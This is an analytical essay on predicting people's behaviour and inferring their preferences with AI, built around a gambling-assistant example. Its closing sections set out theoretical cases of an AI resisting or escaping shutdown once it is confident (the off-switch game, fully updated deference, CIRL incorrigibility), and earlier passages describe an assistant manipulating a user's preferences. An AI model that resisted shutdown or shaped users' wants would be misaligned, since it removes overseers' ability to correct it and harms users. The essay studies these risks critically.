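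The differences are small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations across experiments for instruction-following, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for vision. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. But the differences seem to be growing. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

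The likely reason is that post-training rewards correct answers, and people often give incorrect ones. A base model learns people's shortcuts and biases from the text they write, and training for correct reasoning then removes some of them. The gap was largest in reasoning and language tasks, which fits this explanation. Binz and colleagues tested whether post-trained models were just overconfident, and found that overconfidence could not fully explain the gap.

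An ordinary chat assistant is slightly worse at predicting a person's choices than the base model underneath it. Post-training can also improve prediction. Centaur was post-trained on human choices, and in the Psych-201 tests it predicted people better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks that were not in its training data. A developer who wanted to predict people could presumably train a model the same way.

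The 2026 study also gave the models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. This made essentially no difference to how well the models predicted individual responses. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations across models and remained negligible in experiments on child development, where age affects behaviour.

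### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model built from one person's data and meant to answer or choose as that person would. In most published work, researchers build one without any training. They put the person's earlier answers, or an interview with them, into a language model's prompt and ask the model to answer new questions in the same way.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues established the approach in 2024 with long interviews of 1,052 Americans. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) summarise the method in *Synthetic Personalities*. An AI system interviewed each person for two hours, and the transcript, about 6,500 words, went into the prompt for a "twin", an AI simulation of that person. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, Park's team asked participants the test questions again two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of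 1 would mean the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the interview-based twins scored 0.83, while twins given only demographic information scored 0.74.

The 0.09 difference is evidence that information about an individual improves prediction, though how far this generalises is unclear. The twins did worse on economic games (0.66). Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

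Olivier Toubia and colleagues then released a public benchmark, Twin-2K-500, with answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Toubia team's twins reached 71.7% accuracy on held-out questions, or 87.7% of people's own test-retest consistency. These figures imply that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers. The original study did not check how well a model would do with demographics alone, so the results don't show how much the twins gained from each person's detailed answers.

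Peng and colleagues, including Toubia, ran that check by inviting the same participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to likelihood of applying for a job. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
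| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model, nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the top two rows is small enough to be chance (p = 0.37).

### How a twin can be 75% accurate and barely personal

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. Suppose ten people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers are 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. A program that answers 5 for everybody, using no information about any of the ten, is off by 0.8 points on average. The scale spans 6 points, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6, or about 0.87. Even random answers would score about 0.66, because a short scale limits how far off an answer can be.

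The results in the table follow the same pattern. Going from random answers to a full twin raises accuracy by 0.119. Of this, 0.105 comes from the language model's ability to produce typical answers without any information about the person. Demographics add 0.012, and the rest of the roughly 500 answers, which took participants well over two hours to provide, add 0.002.

Dividing a prediction score by people's own consistency raises the score of an uninformed guess in the same proportion, so it doesn't show how much individual data improves the predictions. Measuring that improvement requires running the comparison without the individual data.

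The twins do slightly better on correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this differs from accuracy with two people of similar demographics who rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so the two methods are equally accurate here, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

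A service that wants to find the customers most at risk from gambling needs to rank people correctly, so the rise in correlation from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with the full profile is somewhat useful. The relationship is still weak, since squaring the correlations shows that the predictions account for roughly 2% of the differences between people with demographics and 4% with the full profile. The correlation of 0.080 for a model with no personal data arises because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, so it doesn't reflect knowledge of any individual.

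Some studies report much higher correlations because they correlate each person's answers with the twin's across many questions. If nearly everyone likes holidays more than tax returns, a model that reproduces this preference will correlate well with each person without distinguishing between them. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across questions for each person and across people for each question. The correlations across questions were medium to large. Most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

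A questionnaire study found a similar problem with predicting personality. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. For openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores sampled from the general population. But two much smaller models that saw no posts were off by 0.47.

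The average also hid a large imbalance. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people who scored highest on openness and about 1.1 for the quarter who scored lowest. Because most people in this sample scored high, a model that describes everyone as fairly open will look accurate on average while misjudging the people who differ most from the rest. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models in this study were old by late 2026, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current systems, but an average can hide this kind of imbalance with any model.

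Newer models have not obviously fixed the problem. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 but also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, among others. The best correlation from any version was 0.232. Zhang and Ma included more recent models such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and accuracy on the Twin-2K-500 tasks stayed between 67.8% and 72.0%.

Kinzinger and Hartmann have the best published result for digital twins, which they built from a German household survey with over 900 answers per person. On 183 other questions from the survey, their best versions reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.590. The correlation is three times the one Peng's team found, but the accuracy is only four percentage points higher, which is another sign that accuracy is a poor measure of how well a twin matches an individual.

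These twins probably did so much better because the test questions came from the same survey as the personal data. The survey covers work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and answers on these subjects are related. For example, someone's job and family situation predict much of how they spend a weekday. Peng's team asked about new situations that had no such connection to the profile. Similarly, when Zhang and Ma predicted personality scores, a selection of the most relevant information about a person worked nearly as well as all of it, while demographics alone did much worse.

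If that is right, how closely personal data resemble the thing being predicted matters more than the amount of data. This would explain why a few weeks of phone use improve predictions of phone use, and why past drinking was the most important input for predicting a lapse, while 500 answers about personality and economic preferences hardly help with an unfamiliar question. A twin of our bettor built from a general questionnaire would probably be poor at predicting what they do at 23:40, and their betting history would be a better basis for the prediction.

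Twins have other faults that would matter especially for predicting impulses. Peng and colleagues found that twins varied less than real people on 154 of 164 outcomes, reasoned more correctly, and under-reported the use of platforms such as Netflix and TikTok. They were also less accurate where people feel pressure to give a respectable answer, and for people with less education and lower incomes. Opening a betting app after resolving not to is neither rational nor respectable, so a twin might well underestimate the chance of it.

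### Forecasting a group and forecasting a person

Suppose 1,000 people have each decided to stop betting, and each independently has a 20% chance of betting tonight. The expected number who bet is 200, and on about 95% of such nights the true number will fall between 175 and 225, because individual differences from the average largely cancel out. That forecast is accurate enough to staff a helpline. But if the forecaster has no information that distinguishes one person from another, any individual they name has only a 20% chance of betting.

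Wang and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment. If the answers from a set of twins match the human distribution perfectly, shuffling those answers among the twins at random leaves the average and spread unchanged, but each twin's answers no longer have any relation to the person it represents. In their own tests, twins could reproduce average effects but provided little information about which individuals departed from the average.

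Cancelling only works for errors that point in different directions. If s is the typical size of the individual errors, n the number of people and b the error that all the twins share, the expected squared error of the group average is roughly

b² + s²/n

Adding more twins shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. In the tests by Peng's team, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. A survey of eight to ten real people would be about as accurate. So forecasting a group is easier than predicting individuals, but a panel of thousands of twins can still produce a precise but wrong estimate.

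Companies are already selling these forecasts. Joon Sung Park founded Simile with the computer scientists Michael Bernstein, who also co-authored LongNAP, and Percy Liang. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reports that Simile's customers include the pharmacy chain CVS Health and Telstra, Australia's largest mobile provider. Customers can use Simile's model to estimate how people would respond to a new product or a changed interface. According to Park, the model also correctly predicted eight of the ten questions analysts asked on a company's earnings call.

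Most of these uses need only a group forecast. A company choosing between two designs or two persuasive messages needs to know which will do better on average, and twins that are poor at telling customers apart might still predict that correctly. The published evidence is more encouraging for group forecasts than for individual ones, although the shared errors remain a problem. Simile trained its model on interviews, transaction records and scientific papers, so it may well do better than the twins in the academic tests.

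The earnings-call figure is weak support for that. Ten questions is a small sample, and the claim has no baseline. Analysts ask many of the same questions every quarter, so someone who had read the last few transcripts might also have scored eight. One of Simile's investors goes further than group forecasts and describes twins of real individuals that "answer what real people will do and why". To support this, the company would need to show how much better its twins predict each person than demographics alone would, on questions unlike those used to build them.

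## Inferring what a person wants from what they are likely to do

Even if a company overcame these difficulties and built a model that predicted our bettor perfectly, it could not tell from records of behaviour alone whether a late-night bet was what the bettor wanted or a lapse. It would also need an assumption about how the bettor makes choices.

### Choice as evidence of desire

The simplest assumption is that people choose what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent the person as maximising a single quantity, utility, and work out from the choices how much they prefer one thing to another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find the same assumption in much of machine learning. For example, many recommender systems show people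 whatever they are most likely to engage with, on the assumption that they find it most rewarding.

Some theorists treat a preference as simply a pattern in someone's choices. Critics object that nobody can interpret a choice without knowing what the person believed they were choosing between. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some facts about the person's state of mind to describe the options, but argues that the preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. On this reading, "they prefer to bet" does little more than summarise their bets. It doesn't follow that making betting easier would leave them better off, which is what an AI assistant would need to know.

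The best reason to defer to people's choices is that outsiders who overrule them are often wrong about what is good for the person, and often have something to gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about an imagined AI that would run the world according to everyone's preferences. They argue that planners lack the necessary knowledge, and that any developer able to build such a system would answer to investors and governments as well as to the people it served.

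Economists who try to correct people's choices face a related objection. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat every departure from textbook rationality as a mistake and then reconstruct what a rational person inside would have chosen, without giving a psychological account of that inner person. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, argues that it is wrong to attribute inconsistent choices to individual error.

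*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) contrasts the views of two interested parties on betting. The National Council on Problem Gambling describes high-risk bettors as "generally highly impulsive", while an executive of the industry's trade association calls betting "an entertainment option". In the paper's field experiment with frequent sports bettors, the average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents for every dollar wagered. Self-control problems also had a significant but smaller effect. Someone who is happy to bet when they expect to break even may not want to lose $7.50 for every $100 they stake, so their bets partly reflect a mistake about the price. The researchers found this mistake by asking participants what they expected, because a record of bets would not have shown it.

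Even if an assistant should defer to people's choices, that gives little support to acting on predictions. At 23:40 the bettor has not yet chosen to bet, and the relevant choice they have made is to stop. An assistant that opens the app because it expects the bettor to open it is making the choice for them.

### One behaviour, many pairs of goals and biases

Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of machine learning methods for inferring people's goals from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a limit on what it can achieve. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer knows neither and sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

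Suppose an observer can already predict a person perfectly in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. Any reward function is still compatible with the person's behaviour, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the same actions.

Suppose our bettor never bets at noon and always bets at 23:40, and that not betting is worth 0.

| | The bet is a wish | The bet is a lapse |
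|---|---|---|
| Value of betting at noon | −1 | −1 |
| Value of betting at 23:40 | +1 | −1 |
| How they choose at noon | Take the better option | Take the better option |
| How they choose at 23:40 | Take the better option | Bet, whatever it is worth |
| What they do | Bet only at 23:40 | Bet only at 23:40 |

Opening the app would help someone who enjoys a bet at the end of the day and harm someone who would rather never bet. Another year of the same records would not show which of the two the user is, because both would produce the same entries.

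Other behaviour seems more informative, such as the person installing a gambling blocker one lunchtime. This makes sense if the nightly bets are lapses, because someone who expects to choose badly later has a reason to prevent it. But the bets could still reflect what the person wants, if guilt led them to install the blocker against their own interests. Most people would find that explanation less plausible, and they would probably be right about this bettor. However, they would be assuming that people choose better when they are calm than when they have an urge, which the records don't establish.

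Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not help in inferring what a person wants from their behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Someone who wants to bet and pursues that goal sensibly behaves exactly like someone who hates betting and reliably does the opposite of what they want, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Another very simple explanation, revealed preference taken literally, is that people want exactly what they do at every moment. It is simple because it leaves out habits, urges and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic explanation would be more complex, but they present this as a conjecture.

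People nevertheless regularly recognise one another's lapses, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation alone. A machine would need such assumptions too. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one approach, learning how goals lead to behaviour from cases where the goal is already known. Somebody has to supply those goals, as the participants in the alcohol studies did when they said they wanted to abstain.

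Knowing what kind of bias a person has may not be enough to infer what they want either. Psychologists often model people as discounting the future hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a reward of 30. Before buying, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. At the gym, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

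Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount in this way, even unlimited behavioural data generally leaves too much uncertainty about their goals to identify the best course of action. It also isn't obvious what "best" means, since the person wants one thing when buying the membership and another when at the gym.

False beliefs add another ambiguity. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a person who misperceives results at a fixed rate can act exactly like an unbiased person facing different odds. If a bet wins 40% of the time and the bettor registers one loss in six as a win, they will behave like an unbiased person whose bets win half the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). A betting company can notice this more easily than most observers because it sees the results as well as the bets. Biechy and colleagues also show how to detect a different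 bias, in which people discount evidence against their existing beliefs. The observer forces a run of failures, which for the bettor would mean rigging the bets, and watches whether the person gives up.

Brain activity might reveal more about what a person wants than their actions do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob and calling his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his are stronger. Her call alone doesn't show which. A brain implant might one day detect the difference in her reasoning, although somebody would first have to establish what each signal meant.

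### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, assume that one particular part of a person has the real preferences and ask what happens to a platform that looks only at behaviour. They compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

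Kleinberg and colleagues model a person using a feed of posts or videos as having a reflective self and an impulsive self. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until that self has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Spending time on an item also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving.

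On average, the reflective self gets value from 1/(1 − q) items, then sits through another p/(1 − p) that are worth nothing to it. This gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items viewed | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
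| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the person stays away. A platform that adjusts moreishness to maximize session length will therefore settle on 20 items, which leaves the person no better off than if they had never visited. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the platform can vary only moreishness and the content is worth more than its cost to begin with.

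If the platform had instead improved its content, so that q rose to 0.95 with no moreishness, the average session would also have been 20 items, but welfare would have been 20. Average session length can't distinguish the two cases. The problem arises even though the platform in the model aims to make its users happy, because it has no other measure of whether they are. If moreish content is also more enjoyable, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

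Users can try to correct the platform through their behaviour, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) finds, in a related model, that the reflective self may have to give up some engagement to steer the recommendations.

The model fits our bettor only in part. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the impulsive self takes over afterwards. That describes someone who planned to bet for ten minutes and stayed for two hours, but our bettor's impulse is to open the app in the first place. The model does explain why heavy users sometimes quit abruptly, which would be puzzling if their long sessions were a sign of satisfaction.

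### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

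Overall, people rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, but they rated the political tweets that the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are below the conventional threshold for a small effect. The ranking had a larger effect on tone. Its tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility across political lines (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27), but also a little happier (0.12).

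Twitter's experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Judged by behaviour, the ranking therefore succeeded, but it did almost nothing to give people what they said they wanted. One likely reason, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), is that clicks and views disproportionately record fast, emotional reactions. But the audit found a clear conflict only for political tweets and did not measure whether the ranking left people worse off overall, so it is far from confirming the worst case in Kleinberg's model.

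Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each person's roughly 20 tweets by what the person had said they wanted. This made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. This is only limited evidence of what such a feed would be like, because there were so few tweets to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. Still, it suggests that some one-sidedness reflects what people say they want, and not just a weakness that the ranking exploits.

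### Which self counts?

Our bettor may want different things at lunchtime, at 23:40 and the next morning. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences have several layers and that it is unclear which should have authority. The main candidates are present choice, considered judgement, later endorsement and the norms of the system's role.

Going by present choice means letting the person open the app. This requires no theory of their true self and gives outsiders little room to impose their own views. But it always favours the most recent choice, and respect for choices doesn't explain why that choice should cancel the earlier decision to stop. People's approval in the moment can also be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found that users gave above-average ratings to interactions flagged as potentially disempowering.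 The researchers note that this could reflect a weakness of short-term ratings, or a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

Going by considered judgement supports the decision to stop, which fits Frankfurt's view that it matters which desires people want to act on. It also allows for correcting mistakes, such as the belief that betting costs nothing on average. In practice, though, someone's considered judgement is hard to find out. *Compass* (2026) describes a video feed that asks people as they scroll what they want on reflection, because their behaviour can gradually pull the recommendations away from their reflective preferences. The answers may be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing only the order of questions changed what people said about their values.

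People also change their minds permanently. If our bettor, fully aware of the odds, comes to value a small weekly bet, the new view is no better or worse informed than the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that asking what someone would want with more information cannot settle such a case.

A more worrying problem is that a person's considered judgement can become a justification for controlling them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot which served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them. An assistant that froze the bettor's bank account and locked their phone every evening might prevent every lapse, but a bettor who wants to stop has not necessarily agreed to those measures.

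Later endorsement seems to offer a check on both sides, since the assistant could ask the person the next morning whether it had done the right thing. But the answer can depend on luck. A bettor who might have been relieved that the assistant stopped them might instead be delighted if they went ahead and won £300. Averaging the answers over many mornings would reduce this problem.

A person's later endorsement does not show that a system acted well if the system produced that endorsement. An assistant could spend two months sending the bettor tips and stories about big wins, until they sincerely say they love betting and are glad it helped them start again. That assistant would meet the standard of later endorsement. A strict assistant could similarly earn gratitude by teaching the person to distrust their own judgement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024)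 raises the same objection using a user called Alice, who would have been horrified by the result before the system influenced her. It also shows that common training methods can reward a system for influencing what its users want.

One possible fix is to count only the endorsement the person would have given without the system's influence, but nobody can observe what that would have been. Another is to also require the agreement of the person's earlier self. That would rule out the two-month campaign, but it would also rule out some changes that people are rightly glad of, such as coming to enjoy something they once dismissed.

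Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow norms suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy a single set of preferences. They suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, helps them make informed decisions, does not manipulate them, and recognises that their values can take priority over an immediate request. By these standards, our assistant should not sell an advertiser access to the bettor in a weak moment, whether the bet reflects a real wish or a lapse. The proposal's main advantage is that it rules out some actions without solving the identification problem.

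This approach doesn't avoid the problem altogether, because the assistant still has to judge what someone's values are before it can give them priority over the person's requests. People also have to agree on the norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate them, which in this case would presumably include the gambling industry. And if social norms help to form preferences in the first place, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues, they are not a neutral way to settle a person's conflicting desires. For example, someone may resolve to stop betting because it is ruining them, or because their family disapproves of a hobby they can afford.

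In the bettor's case, the assistant does best to use both role norms and the person's considered judgement. The norms forbid exploiting the moment, and the person's own decision to stop betting gives the assistant reason to treat the coming bet as a probable lapse. Without that decision, a predicted bet would give the assistant no reason to think anything was wrong.

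## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The bettor has decided to stop, so tonight's bet is probably a lapse, but the assistant can't be sure and still has to choose what to do. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, a survey of systems that act before anyone asks them to, argues that researchers need to work out when, how and whether a system should act, as well as make its predictions more accurate. There is a simple mathematical rule for this, provided somebody can say how much a right action helps and how much a wrong one harms.

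### Weighing right guesses against wrong ones

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

Horvitz's method is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Let p be the probability that the person wants the action, B the benefit if they do and C the cost if they don't. In the simplest case, waiting is worth zero, and

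value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C

Acting therefore beats waiting when

p > C/(B + C)

If a mistake would do as much harm as a success would do good, the system needs to be more than 50% sure that its prediction is right before it acts. If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, it needs to be more than 90% sure.

A question costs the person some time and attention, q, whatever they answer. If the answer is reliable, the system then acts only when the person wants it to, so

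value of asking = pB − q

Asking is better than waiting when q is less than pB, and better than acting when q is less than (1 − p)C, the average damage from the mistakes that asking prevents. If q is small enough, the system should wait when p is low, ask when p is moderate and act when p is high.

LongNAP, the model that predicts people's next two minutes on a phone, got the gist right about 26% of the time when it was most confident. At that accuracy, acting is justified only if a mistake loses less than about 0.35 (0.26/0.74) of what a correct action gains. If a correct action saves ten seconds, a wrong one may waste at most three and a half. Opening the wrong app might meet that limit, but messaging the wrong colleague would not. If a mistake also wastes ten seconds, acting loses 4.8 seconds on average, and asking is worthwhile only if the person can read and answer the question in under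 2.6 seconds.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it treats a benchmark hit rate as a calibrated probability. A system is calibrated if about 26% of the predictions to which it gives a 26% chance come true. LongNAP's figure is an average over different people and actions, and some actions are much easier to predict than others. The figure also includes predictions that got the details wrong, but an assistant that sends a message has to get them right.

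A bigger problem is that p in Horvitz's rule is the probability that the person wants the action, not that they will do it. The difference mattered little for LookOut, which learned from its user's behaviour. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as an example of one that called for scheduling. That works because people rarely open their calendars against their better judgement. A betting assistant that learned the same way would store every bet a person made against their better judgement as an example of them wanting help to bet.

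Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be more confident before acting. A system can also reduce the harm by doing less. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

### What a question costs

Designers often measure the burden of questions by counting them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. For example, asking a customer to confirm their only order wastes their time, but asking whether they would accept a particular replacement is useful because only they can answer. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched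 this measure 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then limited eight language models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73%, and the models still earned 86 to 94% of the reward they got with unlimited questions, so most of the extra questions added little. However, another language model simulated the customers and, unlike our bettor, it had a list of preferences that it revealed when asked.

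Questions can also have a downside that users don't notice and a satisfaction survey wouldn't detect. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people whose assistant asked clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but the questions also changed how they engaged with the answer and relied on it. According to the study, when an assistant takes the initiative, users may become more or less likely to inspect and question its output.

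### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

Horvitz treats asking as a courtesy that is sometimes worth the interruption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use similar mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* to argue that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is trying to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

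Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and the robot switching itself off is worth 0. If the person reliably approves good actions and stops bad ones, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 over acting at once by leaving the off switch alone, because it learns from being switched off that the action would have done harm.

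If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, then

value of deferring = 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e

Deferring now beats acting only if e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong. More generally, when the gain and the loss are the same size and p is above one half, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be mistaken than it is.

The advantage of asking can be much smaller when the stakes are uneven. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. The booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −10 to +90, so the assistant is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If she gives a misleading answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better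 by not asking, because booking a bad hotel loses at most 10 while missing a good one can lose up to 90.

Neth accepts that an error rate above 1% may be too pessimistic, but points out that a similar example works for any rate above zero if the assistant is confident enough. Misleading answers seem common, since people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. An assistant could also ask Alice and then book the hotel whatever she said, listening to her without deferring to her. Neth observes that this is no improvement.

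### When the answer is an impulse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that people make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. For adults, they mostly assume that errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. But an urge biases a person's answer in one direction, and the bias may be strongest when the stakes are high.

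Suppose, given the bettor's resolution, there is a 20% chance that tonight's bet is a real wish and an 80% chance that it is a lapse. Opening the app for them is worth +10 if the bet is a real wish and −10 if it is a lapse. The assistant could ask at lunchtime or at 23:40 whether to open the app tonight.

| | Question at lunchtime | Question at 23:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if the bet is a wish | 100% | 100% |
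| Chance of "yes" if the bet is a lapse | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the bet is a wish, after a "yes" | 71% | 22% |
| Average value of following the answer | +1.2 | −5.2 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. At 23:40 a "yes" provides almost no evidence, because the bettor would probably say it either way, while a "no" is very informative because it goes against the urge. The assistant should therefore obey a "no" immediately and not open the app in response to a "yes".

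A question provides useful information only if some answer would change what the system does. Here the assistant should leave the app closed whatever the bettor answers, so asking at 23:40 whether to open it provides no useful information. Asking whether the bettor wants to stop might still be worthwhile if it helps them think, but the purpose would be to influence them rather than to learn what they want.

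If an assistant declines to open the betting app, the bettor can still open it themselves. Overruling them would be much harder to justify. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that always obeys. But the proof assumes that the robot has a good model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more often than it should, and the person may be better off with one that simply obeys. For example, a bettor might open the app to withdraw their balance and close the account. If the assistant's model doesn't include that possibility, it would treat this visit as a lapse too. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side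 of obedience.

### When a confident system stops deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot defers only because it is uncertain, and learning reduces its uncertainty. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the most it can gain by deferring falls from 4 to 0.1, and it will act alone if the person errs more than 1% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine dealing with imperfectly rational people will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

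*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, takes the objection further. A machine that could learn what people want by watching them would do even better to avoid being switched off, finish learning and then act on its conclusions. It might therefore resist shutdown while it was still uncertain.

A machine that can't tell wishes from lapses by observing behaviour will never become certain what people want, but that uncertainty would not keep it deferring to them. As Arbital points out, once a machine expects no further evidence to help, it has no reason to keep consulting anyone. It will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

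The danger is a machine that is confident and wrong about what people want. In the examples in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), mistakes in how programmers describe the possible human values remove the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. People need the off switch most when such a mistake has occurred, so an incentive that disappears in those cases provides limited protection.

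Adding artificial doubt is not a good solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that an underconfident one achieves little. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works correctly. Likewise, a plain rule for a phone assistant, such as "never spend money without confirmation", still applies when the estimates of p, B and C are wrong.

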